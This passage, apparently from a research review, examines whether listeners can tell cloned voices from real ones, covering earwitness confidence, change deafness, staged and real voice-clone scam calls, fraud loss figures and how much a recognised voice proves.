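The clones may have scored lower partly because they sounded worse. Software that estimates audio quality gave them only about 2.1 out of five. A person's own voice is also an odd test of familiarity, because people normally hear themselves partly through their skull, which recordings don't capture.

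Shimizu's team also blended each participant's clone with another person's voice in 1% steps. On average, ratings fell below the middle of the scale once the other voice made up about 35% of the blend, so people were fairly tolerant of changes to the voice they know best. Older participants tolerated more of the other voice, which might matter for scams aimed at the elderly. However, this analysis covered only 17 people, and the effect was barely statistically significant.

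### Famous voices

Most tests of familiarity have used famous voices because it is easy to find recordings of celebrities and listeners who know their voices. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), Wenger and co-workers asked 200 Americans whether pairs of clips came from the same person. Each speaker was a stranger, someone the participants had just heard for 30 seconds to two minutes, or a famous person (Donald Trump or Michelle Obama). An early cloning system imitated each speaker from 30 seconds of speech.

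| Speaker | Real pair: "same" | Speaker and clone: "same" | Speaker and clone: "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 90.9% | 17.3% | 50.0% |
| Heard briefly beforehand | 69.6% | 18.5% | 50.3% |
| Famous | 76.4% | 4.1% | 79.9% |

The remaining answers were "not sure". Listeners accepted only 4.1% of the famous clones, but they also accepted fewer of the real pairs when the speaker was famous. If "same" counts as accepting a pair and every other answer as not accepting it, d′, which measures how well listeners separated real pairs from clones, is about 2.3 for strangers and 2.5 for famous speakers. By this measure, listeners did only slightly better when they knew the voice. They accepted fewer famous clones mostly because they applied a stricter standard for saying "same". There were only two famous speakers, so even that small advantage could come from how well the software happened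 to copy them.

*Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) cites the last column of the table as an accuracy of about 50% for unfamiliar voices and 80% for familiar ones. This is confusing because an accuracy of 50% would normally mean guessing. Wenger's listeners were not guessing, since they never answered "different" when both clips were real recordings of the same stranger.

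López-Jareño and her co-authors expected their Spanish listeners to judge the celebrity interviews more accurately when they knew the celebrity's voice, but familiarity made no reliable difference. Listeners were right on 76.7% of clips when they said they knew the voice and 73.9% when they said they didn't. However, each person judged only about 20 of these clips, so the experiment could have missed a benefit of several percentage points.

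Familiarity with a speaker might even make cloned speech harder to detect. Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, describes preliminary results from 120 people in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Participants recognised 63% of AI-generated clips of Trump as fake, compared with about 73% for Linus Sebastian, a technology presenter with a smaller following. One listener thought the speaker was an "idiot" and concluded that it must be the real Trump. McVean suggests that what people know and feel about a speaker can distract them from the sound.

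This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of familiarity from other differences between the speakers. Trump's clones may have been better, perhaps because so many recordings of him exist. A fairer comparison would play the same clips to people who know Sebastian's voice well and people who have never heard it. The article also doesn't report accuracy for real clips, so we can't rule out that listeners answered "real" more often for Trump whatever they heard.

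The words of a fake political speech can give listeners another clue. Groh and co-workers tested such speeches in 2024. Sun and colleagues report that people in that study found the fakes harder to identify when the voice came from text-to-speech software than when it came from an actor. Barrington and her co-authors report that people who heard only the audio did better than chance but worse than those who also saw the video. They caution that most listeners know politicians' voices well, and that political speeches have an unusual rhythm and content. A voter can reject a fake because the politician would never hold that view, but the content is little help when a relative's voice says the car has broken down.

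Listeners can recognise whose voice a clone copies and still hear that it is artificial. In *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice*, Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues (2026) showed an animated character to 65 followers of two online content creators. The character spoke once with the cloned voice of a creator they followed and once with that of an unknown person. Comments on the creator's clone mostly mentioned the resemblance. Participants commonly described both voices as artificial or monotonous, and they called the unknown voice natural or expressive slightly more often than the creator's. The character was stiffly animated, so participants had little reason to think the creator was really speaking, and their comments don't show what they would believe on the phone.

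The University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) announced in August that members of the public would compare real recordings of Caine with a licensed replica of his voice by ElevenLabs. The researchers, from York and the University of Southampton, want to find linguistic features that distinguish the replica from the real voice. The test is under way, but no results had appeared by early December. The researchers will learn more about the effect of familiarity if some of the participants don't know Caine's voice.

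### Does knowing the speaker protect a listener?

The best reason to expect people close to a speaker to detect a clone is that they know much more about the voice than a short sample contains. In Kanber's study of couples, people often rejected real recordings of their partner that software had altered. Someone that close might also notice a pause or a stressed word where the speaker would never put one, just as one listener in San Segundo's study recognized a celebrity's clone by its accent.

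Cloning software is designed to reproduce a speaker's usual sound, and people who know the speaker well have learned to accept wide variation in the voice. A mother has heard her son with a cold, half asleep and on a bad line, so she can think of more innocent explanations for an odd recording than a stranger can. Her experience might help her notice a flaw in a cloned voice but also lead her to excuse it.

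Evidence that familiarity protects people would have to show that friends and relatives catch more clones than strangers do without rejecting more real recordings. There seems to be no published experiment in which a speaker's friends or relatives and strangers judged whether the same clips of that speaker were real or cloned. Researchers have staged scam calls between relatives, but they measured whether people complied, not how accurately people judge a voice when asked whether it is real. López-Jareño and her co-authors call for tests with friends and acquaintances, and McVean plans to study friends and family.

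*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes the nearest result, from an earlier team that cloned the voice of a professor whom the participants knew. The participants correctly recognised the clone in only 37% of cases. This is discouraging, but the figure alone doesn't show whether familiarity helped, because strangers might have done even worse and the participants might have been reluctant to call anything fake. A professor's voice, heard in lectures, is also less familiar than a partner's.

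Rosi's experiment had most of what a proper test requires, including clones and real recordings of the same people, and both listeners who knew them and listeners who didn't. Asking both groups which clips were real would have given a hit rate and a false alarm rate for each group. A proper test should also vary how much recorded speech the software uses to make each clone, because that may affect how often the clones pass as real.

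People close to a speaker probably do catch some clones that would fool a stranger, especially clones made from short samples. Rosi's ratings suggest this, although the results for famous voices give little support. Any advantage may shrink as cloning improves. Software already imitates a person's way of speaking better when it has several minutes of their speech, and many people have posted that much online.

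## Do listeners know when they are right?

Someone who catches only 60% of voice clones could still protect themselves if they knew which of their answers were guesses. They could rely on the answers they felt sure of and check the rest. Whether this works depends on which of three different problems, all called "overconfidence", listeners have.

Suppose three listeners each judge 20 clips and get 12 right. Chloe predicted she would get 16 right, so she overrated her ability. Dev said he was 90% sure of every answer, which would be justified only if he got about 18 right, so he was too sure of his individual answers. Elif was "certain" of ten answers and "unsure" of the other ten, but she got six right in each group, so her surer answers were no more accurate.

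A listener can have one of these problems without the others. For example, someone might be 95% sure of each of ten answers and get eight right, and 75% sure of each of another ten and get four right. They are overconfident in both sets, but the answers they are more sure of still deserve more trust.

For strangers' voices and good clones, the evidence is strongest for Elif's problem. There is less evidence for the other two than firm claims about listeners' overconfidence suggest.

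### Witnesses at voice parades

In the first experiment in *Voice parade procedures*, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 10 straight after answering. Their confidence averaged about 5.6 and did not reliably differ between parades with and without the perpetrator, although they did far worse when he was absent. People who answered correctly were no more confident than people who answered wrongly. (The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so a rating of 5.6 doesn't mean that someone thought they had a 56% chance of being right.)

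The paper cites six earlier studies that found at best a weak link between confidence and accuracy. Woldan (2025) also found that accuracy did not differ significantly by confidence rating in a voice line-up, where it never exceeded 55%.

Most of the earlier studies measured the link between confidence and accuracy with a correlation, which can understate how useful confidence is. Suppose 90 of 100 witnesses are 50% sure and 45 of them are right, while the other ten are 90% sure and nine of them are right. These witnesses are perfectly calibrated, and a court would want to know which ten were 90% sure. Yet the correlation is only 0.24, because so few witnesses were very sure.

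Pautz, McDougall and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying unfamiliar voices*, avoided simple correlations and got a mixed result. They tested 541 people on parades of six or nine voices, with samples of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Confidence was meaningfully related to accuracy in only two of the six combinations: nine voices with 60-second samples and six voices with 15-second samples. This pattern is hard to explain. However, the estimated link was positive in all six combinations, and each had only about 90 participants, so a weak link in all six would explain the results at least as well as a link in only two.

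How well listeners' confidence matches their accuracy also depends on how similar the voices are. In *Earwitnesses*, Zetterholm, Sarwar and colleagues (2012) used a parade of six innocent speakers. Listeners were best at rejecting the two whose pitch and speaking rate differed most from the perpetrator's, but were underconfident about them. They were overconfident about the other four, and their confidence ratings for those voices hardly differed between right and wrong answers. This is a problem for the police, because a fair parade needs voices that resemble the suspect's.

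### Does the eyewitness evidence carry over?

Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that an eyewitness's confidence is strongly related to accuracy when the line-up is fair, the officer running it does not influence the witness, and the witness states their confidence immediately, at the first test of their memory. Under these conditions, very confident identifications of a suspect are "remarkably accurate". Many psychologists used to think that confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, which Wixted and Wells argue was a reasonable view only while police procedures were poor.

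*Eyewitness suspect identification* (Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging consensus that the value of a witness's confidence depends on how and when the police run the test. *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research* (2025), a survey of researchers, found that experts now accept that initial confidence from a proper line-up can be informative.

The argument might seem to cover even witnesses who remember the offender poorly. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) compared a study of real line-ups in Houston with a laboratory version. Few witnesses who had seen the person from far away were highly confident, but those few were very accurate. One explanation is that people know their view was poor and require a closer match before they feel certain.

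Earwitnesses don't seem to adjust in this way, at least not enough. Their average confidence was in the middle of the scale on a task that most of them failed. Poor procedure probably isn't the reason, because the parade experiments met most of Wixted and Wells's conditions. A computer ran the test, the researchers had checked that the other voices were plausible choices, and participants rated their confidence immediately.

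Confidence may be informative only for witnesses who pick someone. In *Eyewitness identification performance is not affected by time-of-day optimality*, a study of face line-ups, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.36 for people who chose a face and about zero for people who rejected the line-up. This difference can't explain why the voice parades showed no link between confidence and accuracy, because nearly everyone there chose a voice.

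Memory for a voice heard once may be too weak for confidence to indicate accuracy. Wixted and Mickes leave open whether very confident identifications remain accurate in extremely bad conditions, which may include hearing a stranger's voice for only half a minute. *Voice parade procedures* also cites a 1998 study by Olsson, Juslin and Winman, who measured calibration directly and found confidence less informative for unfamiliar voices than for unfamiliar faces.

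The voice experiments have not fully tested the eyewitness claim. Wixted and Wells's claim is about confident identifications of the suspect. Police can discard a witness's choice of someone they know to be innocent. The analyses in *Voice parade procedures* and by Pautz and colleagues compared correct answers with wrong answers of every kind, so they could have missed a small group of very confident and accurate earwitnesses. Researchers could look for this group by pooling the existing data. Until they find it, courts have no good reason to apply the result for faces to voices.

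Another approach is to ask witnesses for confidence ratings instead of a choice. Brewer and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying the Bad Guy in a Lineup Using Confidence Judgments*, asked eyewitnesses to rate quickly how sure they were that each person in the line-up was the culprit. Using these ratings to classify the decision improved accuracy for faces. *Identifying voices using confidence judgments under deadline pressure* tested the method on 803 people, who were given either an ordinary voice line-up, ratings with a deadline or ratings without one. Neither rating procedure was a promising alternative to the ordinary line-up. The ratings may have contained some information, but not enough to improve on asking witnesses to choose.

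### How jurors respond to a confident witness

The mock-juror studies mentioned earlier, in which volunteers decide invented cases, found that confident witnesses can be persuasive, but much of that research is about eyewitnesses. Pautz and colleagues cite more direct evidence that a witness's stated confidence affects how reliable mock jurors think a voice identification is.

Jurors don't accept a witness's confidence uncritically. Some recent research on eyewitnesses suggests that when people learn a witness had a poor view, their belief in a very confident witness falls more than their belief in a moderately confident one. It would be useful to know whether jurors make the same correction when they learn that an earwitness heard a stranger for only half a minute.

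On present evidence, a jury should give a confident identification from a voice parade at most slightly more weight than an unsure one. The likelihood ratio of about four or five estimated earlier is an average over confident and unsure identifications. Police should still record how confident the witness says they are at the parade, so that a jury can see whether the witness has become more certain by the trial.

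### Confidence about synthetic speech

Ivory and colleagues asked 172 people aged 18 to 30 to rate their confidence in their answer for every clip. The voices came from the October 2024 experiments with clones, and participants could play each clip only once. They were right 54% of the time. On a scale from one to five, their confidence averaged 3.83 when they were right and 3.74 when they were wrong. This difference is statistically reliable but far too small to help anyone decide which answers to trust.

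In a second analysis, the average AUROC was 0.48, slightly below the chance level of 0.5, which would mean people tended to be more confident when they were wrong. This conflicts with the first result, and Ivory and colleagues don't explain why, but confidence was almost useless as a sign of accuracy in both analyses. People give many identical ratings on a five-point scale, and the way the calculation handles these ties may have affected the score.

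These listeners could not have done much better, because they could barely hear a difference between the clips. Their average d′ was 0.20. In the standard bell-curve model, a listener with that sensitivity and perfect insight into their own impressions would have an AUROC of about 0.53. The same participants scored 0.59 for synthetic faces, where their d′ was 0.85 and the model's maximum is about 0.64. Ivory and colleagues suggest that insight may differ between faces and voices, but most of the gap could be because the voices were harder to judge.

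Participants failed to notice how much harder the voices were. Their average confidence was 3.79 for voices and 3.74 for faces, although they were right on 65% of the faces. People who were confident about faces were usually confident about voices too. Confidence on one task accounted for 66% of the variation in confidence on the other, while skill on one accounted for only 2% of the variation in skill on the other. The ratings seem to reflect a person's general tendency to feel sure at least as much as what they heard.

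*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to a fraudulent call. Twenty-two Americans heard 16 openings of scam calls, half read by people and half by generic AI voices. Their accuracy was 37.5%, with "unsure" counted as a wrong answer. Bhatti and colleagues call this worse than guessing, but that scoring makes the comparison with a 50% guessing rate misleading. Sensitivity, which measures how well listeners could tell the human and AI voices apart, was close to zero, so they were probably guessing.

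Many listeners were nevertheless confident. The most common answer was wrong for 11 of the 16 clips, right for four and tied for one. "Very confident" was the most common rating for five of the 11, but it was not the sole most common rating for any of the four. These ratings include everyone who heard each clip, so they don't show how confident the mistaken listeners were.

Listeners also made some confident mistakes about real voices. When a person read an urgent banking script, 68% of listeners thought the voice was AI, and "very confident" was again the most common rating. If people are becoming more suspicious of real recordings, as Müller and Choong argue, such mistakes could become more common.

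Erscoi and Kinnunen describe their 47 listeners as systematically overconfident, citing an average confidence of 71.5% and an accuracy of 60%. But the confidence figure comes from individual listeners rating their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, while the accuracy figure is the share of 20 clips that the group's combined marks classified correctly. The listeners may well have been overconfident, but the 11.5-point gap doesn't measure how overconfident they were.

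Overconfidence isn't universal either. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) tested hearing, deaf and hard-of-hearing people on deepfake videos and converted their confidence ratings to a scale from 50% to 100%. Hearing participants were underconfident when they gave low ratings and well calibrated when they gave high ones. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were moderately overconfident. Hearing participants caught about 90% of the fakes in which only the sound had been altered, so the result may not apply to clones that are much harder to detect.

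### How good people think they are

To find out whether people overrate their ability to spot voice clones, researchers would have to ask them to predict their score and then test them. No published study seems to have done this. A survey that only asks people how good they are can't show whether they overrate themselves, because it doesn't measure how well they do.

The nearest comparison is *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), which used videos with sound. Its 110 participants judged 40 videos twice and saw the right answer after each judgment. They then rated their overall confidence once, from 0% to 100%. Confidence averaged 78% and accuracy 66%. With a second set of videos, the figures were 77% and 64%.

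These participants had Chloe's problem, though they rated their confidence after the test and may not have taken "confidence" to mean the share of answers they had got right. More confident people did better on the first set of videos (a correlation of 0.36), but confidence was not reliably related to accuracy on the second. Other research is similarly mixed. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) notes that people tend to be overconfident about deepfakes, but some studies have found a modest positive link between confidence and accuracy.

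The best-known study of this subject is *Fooled twice: People cannot detect deepfakes but think they can* (2021), by Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra. It tested videos, not voices, but Bhatti and colleagues cite it in their review of research on audio deepfakes, which makes the evidence on voices look stronger than it is.

### Why confidence might be a poor guide

Few people get reliable feedback on their judgments of voices. Someone who takes a synthetic voice in an advertisement for a real one will probably never find out. But a lack of feedback can't fully explain why people overrate themselves, since Hashmi's participants were told the right answer every time and still did so. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* cites evidence that training games can improve calibration, so the form of the feedback may matter. A study could easily test whether people learn more from seeing their overall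 score than from seeing each answer marked.

People also get most of their experience from easy cases. Callers are usually who they sound like, and Kanber's couples recognised their partner in almost 99% of unaltered sentences. Listeners seem to know when familiarity helps them. In *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity*, people who knew the speakers rated their confidence at an average of 5.70, against 3.61 for people who didn't, and they also sorted the voices better. But someone who has recognised friends correctly for decades may carry too much of that confidence over to a stranger or a clone. This would explain why Zetterholm's listeners were underconfident about the easy voices and overconfident about the hard ones.

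Listeners may also feel certain about a good clone because they recognise the voice easily and take that ease as evidence that the person is really speaking. This is plausible, but the experiments on confidence used strangers' voices or videos, so they did not test it.

Listeners can also be sure because they noticed something they believe only a human would do. Many of Bhatti's participants treated an "um", a pause or a stumble as a sign of a real person. But the scripts for the human and AI voices included the same hesitations, so hearing one did not help listeners tell them apart. In the experiment by Ivory and colleagues, people who said they relied more on inflection were more likely to judge voices real, but no more likely to be right.

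## What happens on a real call, when nobody has warned the listener?

Most of the people who judged synthetic speech in these experiments knew that some clips were fake, and their only task was to listen for flaws. Someone who answers the phone has to follow what the caller wants and think of a reply. They often expect a particular person before they hear a word, and the phone line removes some of the detail in the voice. If the caller reports an accident, they may be too frightened to think about how the caller sounds.

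Listeners can ask questions on a call, which they can't do with a test clip. But people rarely question a caller's identity unless they already have some doubt, and they often miss even a complete change of speaker.

### Missing a change of speaker

In *Change Deafness*, Vitevitch (2003) asked students to repeat 100 single words as quickly as they could. For 12 of the students, the voice changed from one man's to another's after 50 words and a minute's rest. Five of the 12 said yes when asked afterwards whether both halves had the same voice. The break does not explain these misses, since eight of 14 students missed the change in a second experiment without one.

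The two men did not sound much alike. Another 20 students, who only had to compare the voices, correctly said "different" for more than 90% of the pairs with two speakers and "same" for more than 96% of the pairs with one speaker. The students repeating words could presumably have heard the difference too, but their task gave them no reason to listen for it.

The students' speed gives some support to this explanation. Those who missed the change repeated easy words about 30 to 40 milliseconds faster after it than before, much as people do when they keep hearing one voice, so they may have gone on treating the second man as the first. But one of these groups had only five people, so the timings are only weak evidence.

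Fenn, Shintel and colleagues (2011), in *When less is heard than meets the ear*, tried the same trick in a phone conversation. According to Jarrett (2011), in *Change deafness*, a young woman interviewed each participant, supposedly about memories of smells. After the third of 12 questions, a different woman took over without saying so. In the first two experiments, only two of 40 people noticed, even when a "supervisor" asked them directly about a change of voice.

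Participants still remembered something about the voices. When they heard one of the interviewers and a stranger, 74% correctly picked the interviewer. But when they had to say whether the first or second interviewer had interviewed them, they chose each equally often. Fenn and colleagues conclude that people remember only coarse information about a voice and do not continuously monitor its finer details during a conversation. This is a sensible way to listen, because the speaker almost never changes partway through a call.

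Listeners do notice a large enough difference. When a man replaced the woman, 11 of 12 people noticed without warning. Listeners also did much better when they expected a change between two women. Nine of 12 reported it, and six of those nine knew exactly when it happened.

In *Change deafness, dual-task performance, and domain-specific expertise*, Neuhoff and Bochtler (2018) played listeners a radio broadcast of a hockey game that switched halfway from the home team's commentary to the away team's, and 85% missed the switch. People missed a new speaker more often when they had to monitor both the words and the voice, as anyone who suspects a caller has to do.

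The listeners in these experiments didn't know the speakers. Judging by Kanber's couples, people would notice much faster if someone replaced their own partner. A scam call also differs because the voice is a copy from the first word, so the listener hears no switch and has to compare the voice with a memory. The copy resembles the remembered voice far more closely than one interviewer resembled another. The experiments are good evidence that people don't check a voice closely without a reason, but they don't measure how many people would miss a clone of someone they love.

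### Staged scam calls

Before voice cloning was cheap, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, made scam calls to 3,000 people at a university who did not know about the study. They tried ten versions over a working week, some of which appeared to concern taxes. In a follow-up survey, described in ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019), those who had entered Social Security digits said that seeing the company's name as the caller helped convince them. Most of those who got the tax calls said they already knew that the tax authority doesn't phone people like this, and some found a foreign accent suspicious.

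So people relied mainly on what they saw on the screen and what they knew about the supposed caller. The accent was the one feature of the voice that the article mentions, and it is about as coarse as a change from a woman to a man. (These are reasons people gave afterwards, and only from those who chose to answer the survey.)

For *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, Sharevski and colleagues (2025) recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a call in the cloned voice that appeared to come from the first person's number. The researchers then interviewed both.

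The combination was highly persuasive and led the people called to go along with the request. Both members of each pair thought the scam would work especially well in a family emergency, such as a grandchild's arrest or a relative's car accident. The only immediate defence they saw was agreeing on a code word in advance.

A study of this kind can show that the scam works on some people outside a laboratory, and how it feels to them, but it can't give a success rate. Even if all seven callees had complied, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 59% to 100%, and that assumes the seven were typical of the public. The study also didn't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the phone number. That would take four groups, so that the cloned voice and a stranger's voice could each be tested with a known number and an unknown one. Given the evidence from Tu's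 calls, the number may account for much of the scam's success, because people who recognize it expect to hear that person's voice.

In *Sounds Vishy*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) built a system that connects a language model and synthetic speech to a phone line, so that it can hold a conversation without a human caller or a recording. The title refers to "vishing", or voice phishing, which is using a call to get information or money out of somebody. In a controlled experiment with 240 people, the system got many of them to reveal sensitive information, including some who had received explicit warnings about such calls. Participants generally found the conversations realistic.

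### Does it matter whether the caller sounds human?

In an experiment by Bhatti and colleagues, participants heard scam openings about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize. They could not tell AI voices from human ones, even though they knew they were listening for AI voices. About 41% had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes, but these participants got 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong on average, almost the same as the average of ten for the whole group.

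Every clip in this experiment was the start of a scam, though, so a listener who correctly decided that a person was reading the lottery script would be no safer. Some participants recognised that an AI voice isn't proof of fraud either, reasoning that banks commonly use automated systems. A potential victim mostly needs to know whether the request is honest, which is a separate question from whether the caller is human.

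Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, asked 4,100 American adults about both. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript. The scams included a problem with a Mastercard or Gmail account, a request for a donation, a story told to a grandmother about the police, and a sister in distress. The voices came from six AI systems and, for comparison, human callers.

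Across the five scams, 16.5% of people said that they would comply or were unsure. The figure was 36.1% for the call from a sister in distress, the only scam that used a voice clone made with ElevenLabs. But this doesn't show how people respond to a relative's cloned voice, because a survey of thousands could hardly have played each participant their own sister's voice, so they were imagining the relationship. The figure for a human caller asking for a donation was 32.6%, so an appealing story may explain much of the clone's success.

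The experiment's three scams with unknown callers give better evidence about the effect of the story, because all three used the same five AI voice systems. The donation request still got the most compliance, with odds about three times those for the Mastercard call, and the voices can't easily explain that difference.

The best AI voices were about as persuasive as the human ones. Listeners rated one system, Sesame, about as highly as a human caller, and sometimes slightly higher. Whether or not people thought the caller was an AI, persuasiveness predicted compliance better than any other rating, including how human the caller sounded.

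This last finding is weaker than it seems, because the same people rated the caller's persuasiveness and said whether they would comply. Someone inclined to comply would naturally also call the caller persuasive, so the two answers may partly measure the same thing. Still, if a scam had to sound human to work, people who thought they were hearing an AI should have refused almost regardless of what it said, and they did not.

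Participants were poor at telling which callers were AI. They identified about 70% of the AI voices, but recognised the human voices as human only 24% to 46% of the time, which gives a d′ between −0.2 and 0.4. They mostly answered "AI" whichever kind of voice they heard. Participants who often used AI did no better than those who never used it.

People may act differently on a real call than they say they would after hearing a recording in a survey. Having no money at risk could make them say yes too easily. But they were also under no pressure from a live caller, and many people would be embarrassed to admit they would fall for a scam, which could make them say yes less often. The researchers counted "unsure" as possible compliance, which is reasonable for someone who stays on the line but overstates how many would pay.

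Heiding and colleagues think the main danger at present is that AI makes scam calls cheaper, not that it is especially persuasive. They estimate that a human scammer paid American wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the AI systems would make between $1 and $3. Developing the system would cost about $16,000, and the most profitable one would need 226 days of continuous calling to recover that. Cheaper models would quickly make the calls more profitable. On this view, automation will mean many more calls that are about as convincing as the ones people already get.

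### Four cases

In January 2024, Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in which President Biden seemed to tell them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people may have received it. A political consultant, Steven Kramer, arranged the calls, and a magician made the recording with ElevenLabs for $150. The US communications regulator later fined Kramer $6 million.

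The voters had heard Biden's voice for years, but the call lasted only 40 seconds and they couldn't ask the caller anything. The message itself was a clue that the call was fake, because it had a Democratic president asking Democrats to stay at home. We can't tell from the number of calls how many people believed them.

A year later, fraudsters posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff phoned some of the country's richest business people. They asked for money to free journalists kidnapped in the Middle East and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later found and froze in a Dutch account. The callers apparently cloned Crosetto's voice. Their story was also believable because Iran had released an Italian journalist from prison only weeks before. Someone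 who knew the minister mainly from television would hardly have known how he sounds when asking a private favour.

The British energy executive who paid $243,000 in 2019 knew his boss much better than that. According to the company's insurer, he thought he recognised the slight German accent and the "melody" of the voice. He became suspicious only when the caller rang from an Austrian number to ask for a second payment, and the promised reimbursement for the first had not arrived. Neither clue came from the voice. The insurer concluded that software had produced it. If so, the executive's knowledge of his boss's accent and rhythm helped convince him that a clone was real, and we should not assume that such knowledge will help other listeners catch one.

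Some recent scams avoid this comparison. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) reports findings by the security company Group-IB on Balonx, a kit for criminals. One part of the kit phones victims and conducts the whole conversation, using a language model and an ElevenLabs voice to play an invented bank employee called Carolina. KnowBe4 sells security training, so it has an interest in the threat, and the post describes a tool rather than a particular victim. But the design makes sense for a fraudster, because customers have never heard Carolina before and their ability to recognise familiar voices doesn't help them. They have to judge whether the bank would really make this call.

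### Why loss figures can't count clones

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to testimony by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). More than a million of the three million reports concerned imposter scams, in which someone pretends to be, for example, a government office or a company. The FTC (2026) puts losses to these scams at $3.5 billion, an increase of nearly 20%.

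This figure covers imposter scams of many kinds, so it doesn't measure money lost to cloned voices. The category includes text messages about unpaid road tolls, which helped push up reports of government imposters by 40%. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* notes that the scams also arrived by email, social media and search results. Even on the phone, a caller pretending to be a bank clerk can use their own voice.

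The FBI's figures seem more relevant. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* says that the bureau's annual report on internet crime included a section on AI for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The AI could have been used to make a fake social media profile, an identity document, a video or a cloned voice. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* adds that investment scams accounted for $632 million, which leaves about $261 million for all other AI-assisted fraud.

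The FBI thinks the true AI total could be higher, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". Undercounting is likely because many victims never report a fraud, and some who do won't know the voice was synthetic, especially if the clone was good.

But victims can also wrongly blame AI. Project Liberty's *Your voice can be cloned in 10 seconds* (2025) quotes people who received fake emergency calls. One heard a voice just like her grandson's. Another heard what sounded like her daughter crying hysterically before an "officer" took over the call. The voices may have been cloned, but a stranger crying could have had the same effect. Handing the phone to an "officer" also gives the listener less time to judge the supposed relative's voice.

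Suppose 1,000 people lose money to callers posing as relatives, and 50 of the callers used a cloned voice. If the victims were as accurate as Barrington's listeners, who identified 61% of clones and called 33% of real voices AI-generated, about 340 would report a cloned voice, but only about 30 of them would be right. The figure of 50 is invented, and actual victims have more to go on. For example, they know the call was a fraud, though that may make them more likely to suspect AI without making them better at recognising it.

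The number of complaints that mention AI could therefore exceed the number of calls that used voice clones, even if it is a safe minimum for AI-assisted fraud as a whole. A better estimate would need recordings of the calls, which victims seldom have, and an analysis that doesn't depend on how the voice sounded to them. To learn how common clones are among ordinary calls, researchers would also have to sample calls that nobody complained about.

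### Dismissing a genuine voice

People who worry about fakes can make the opposite mistake and take a human voice for AI. In the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues, "AI" was the most common answer for five of the eight human recordings, and Heiding's participants misjudged the human callers more often than not. The mistake would have done no harm in those experiments, because the human callers were reading scams too, but it would matter if the call were genuine, such as one from a hospital or from a son who had crashed the car.

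Public cases mostly involve someone with a reason to deny a recording. In April 2023, a political opponent released audio in which Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. Rajan said the recordings were fabricated. Specialists who examined two clips for the news site Rest of World could not determine whether the first was genuine, but judged the second authentic.

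In the same month, Tesla's lawyers were defending the company in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. They would not vouch for recorded remarks by Elon Musk about its cars' self-driving ability, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. Musk had made some of the remarks on stage at a conference. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling".

Neither case shows that ordinary listeners were fooled, since politicians and companies can cast doubt on a recording for their own benefit. Cheap voice cloning has made that doubt sound more plausible. A listener who can't tell a clone from a real voice can't refute such a denial by listening again.

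Mistakes on private calls are harder to find. The FTC and the FBI count money that people lose to fraudsters, so their figures don't include a daughter who hangs up on her real father. She may discover her mistake within minutes if he calls back, or learn hours later that he needed help. Without a record of these calls, nobody can say whether growing suspicion of voices prevents more harm than it causes.

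## How much does a recognised voice prove, and which checks do better?

A woman whose caller sounds like her daughter has some evidence that her daughter is calling. How strong it is depends on who else the caller might be. The match is fairly strong evidence that the caller isn't a stranger who happens to have a similar voice, but very weak evidence that the voice isn't a clone.

### The value of "it sounds like her"

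In Barrington and colleagues' identity task, the median listener answered "same person" for 100% of pairs of real clips from one speaker, 83.3% of pairs of a speaker and their clone, and 11.1% of pairs of similar-sounding strangers. If these rates held on a call, a listener would be 100 / 11.1 ≈ 9 times as likely to judge the voice to be the daughter's when she was calling as when a similar-sounding stranger was, but only 100 / 83.3 ≈ 1.2 times as likely as when the voice was her clone.

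A likelihood ratio changes the odds by multiplication:

odds after hearing the voice = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose one in ten urgent calls claiming to be from a relative is an impersonation, so the odds that a caller is genuine are 9 to 1. If the impostors are strangers who sound similar, recognising the voice raises the odds to 81 to 1, and the chance of an impersonation falls from 10% to about 1.2%. If they use clones, recognising the voice raises the odds only to 10.8 to 1, and the chance falls only to about 8.5%. A listener usually doesn't know which kind of impostor to expect. If half of them used clones, the chance would fall to about 5%. Cheap voice cloning therefore makes a recognised voice weaker evidence, even if people are as good at recognising voices as before.

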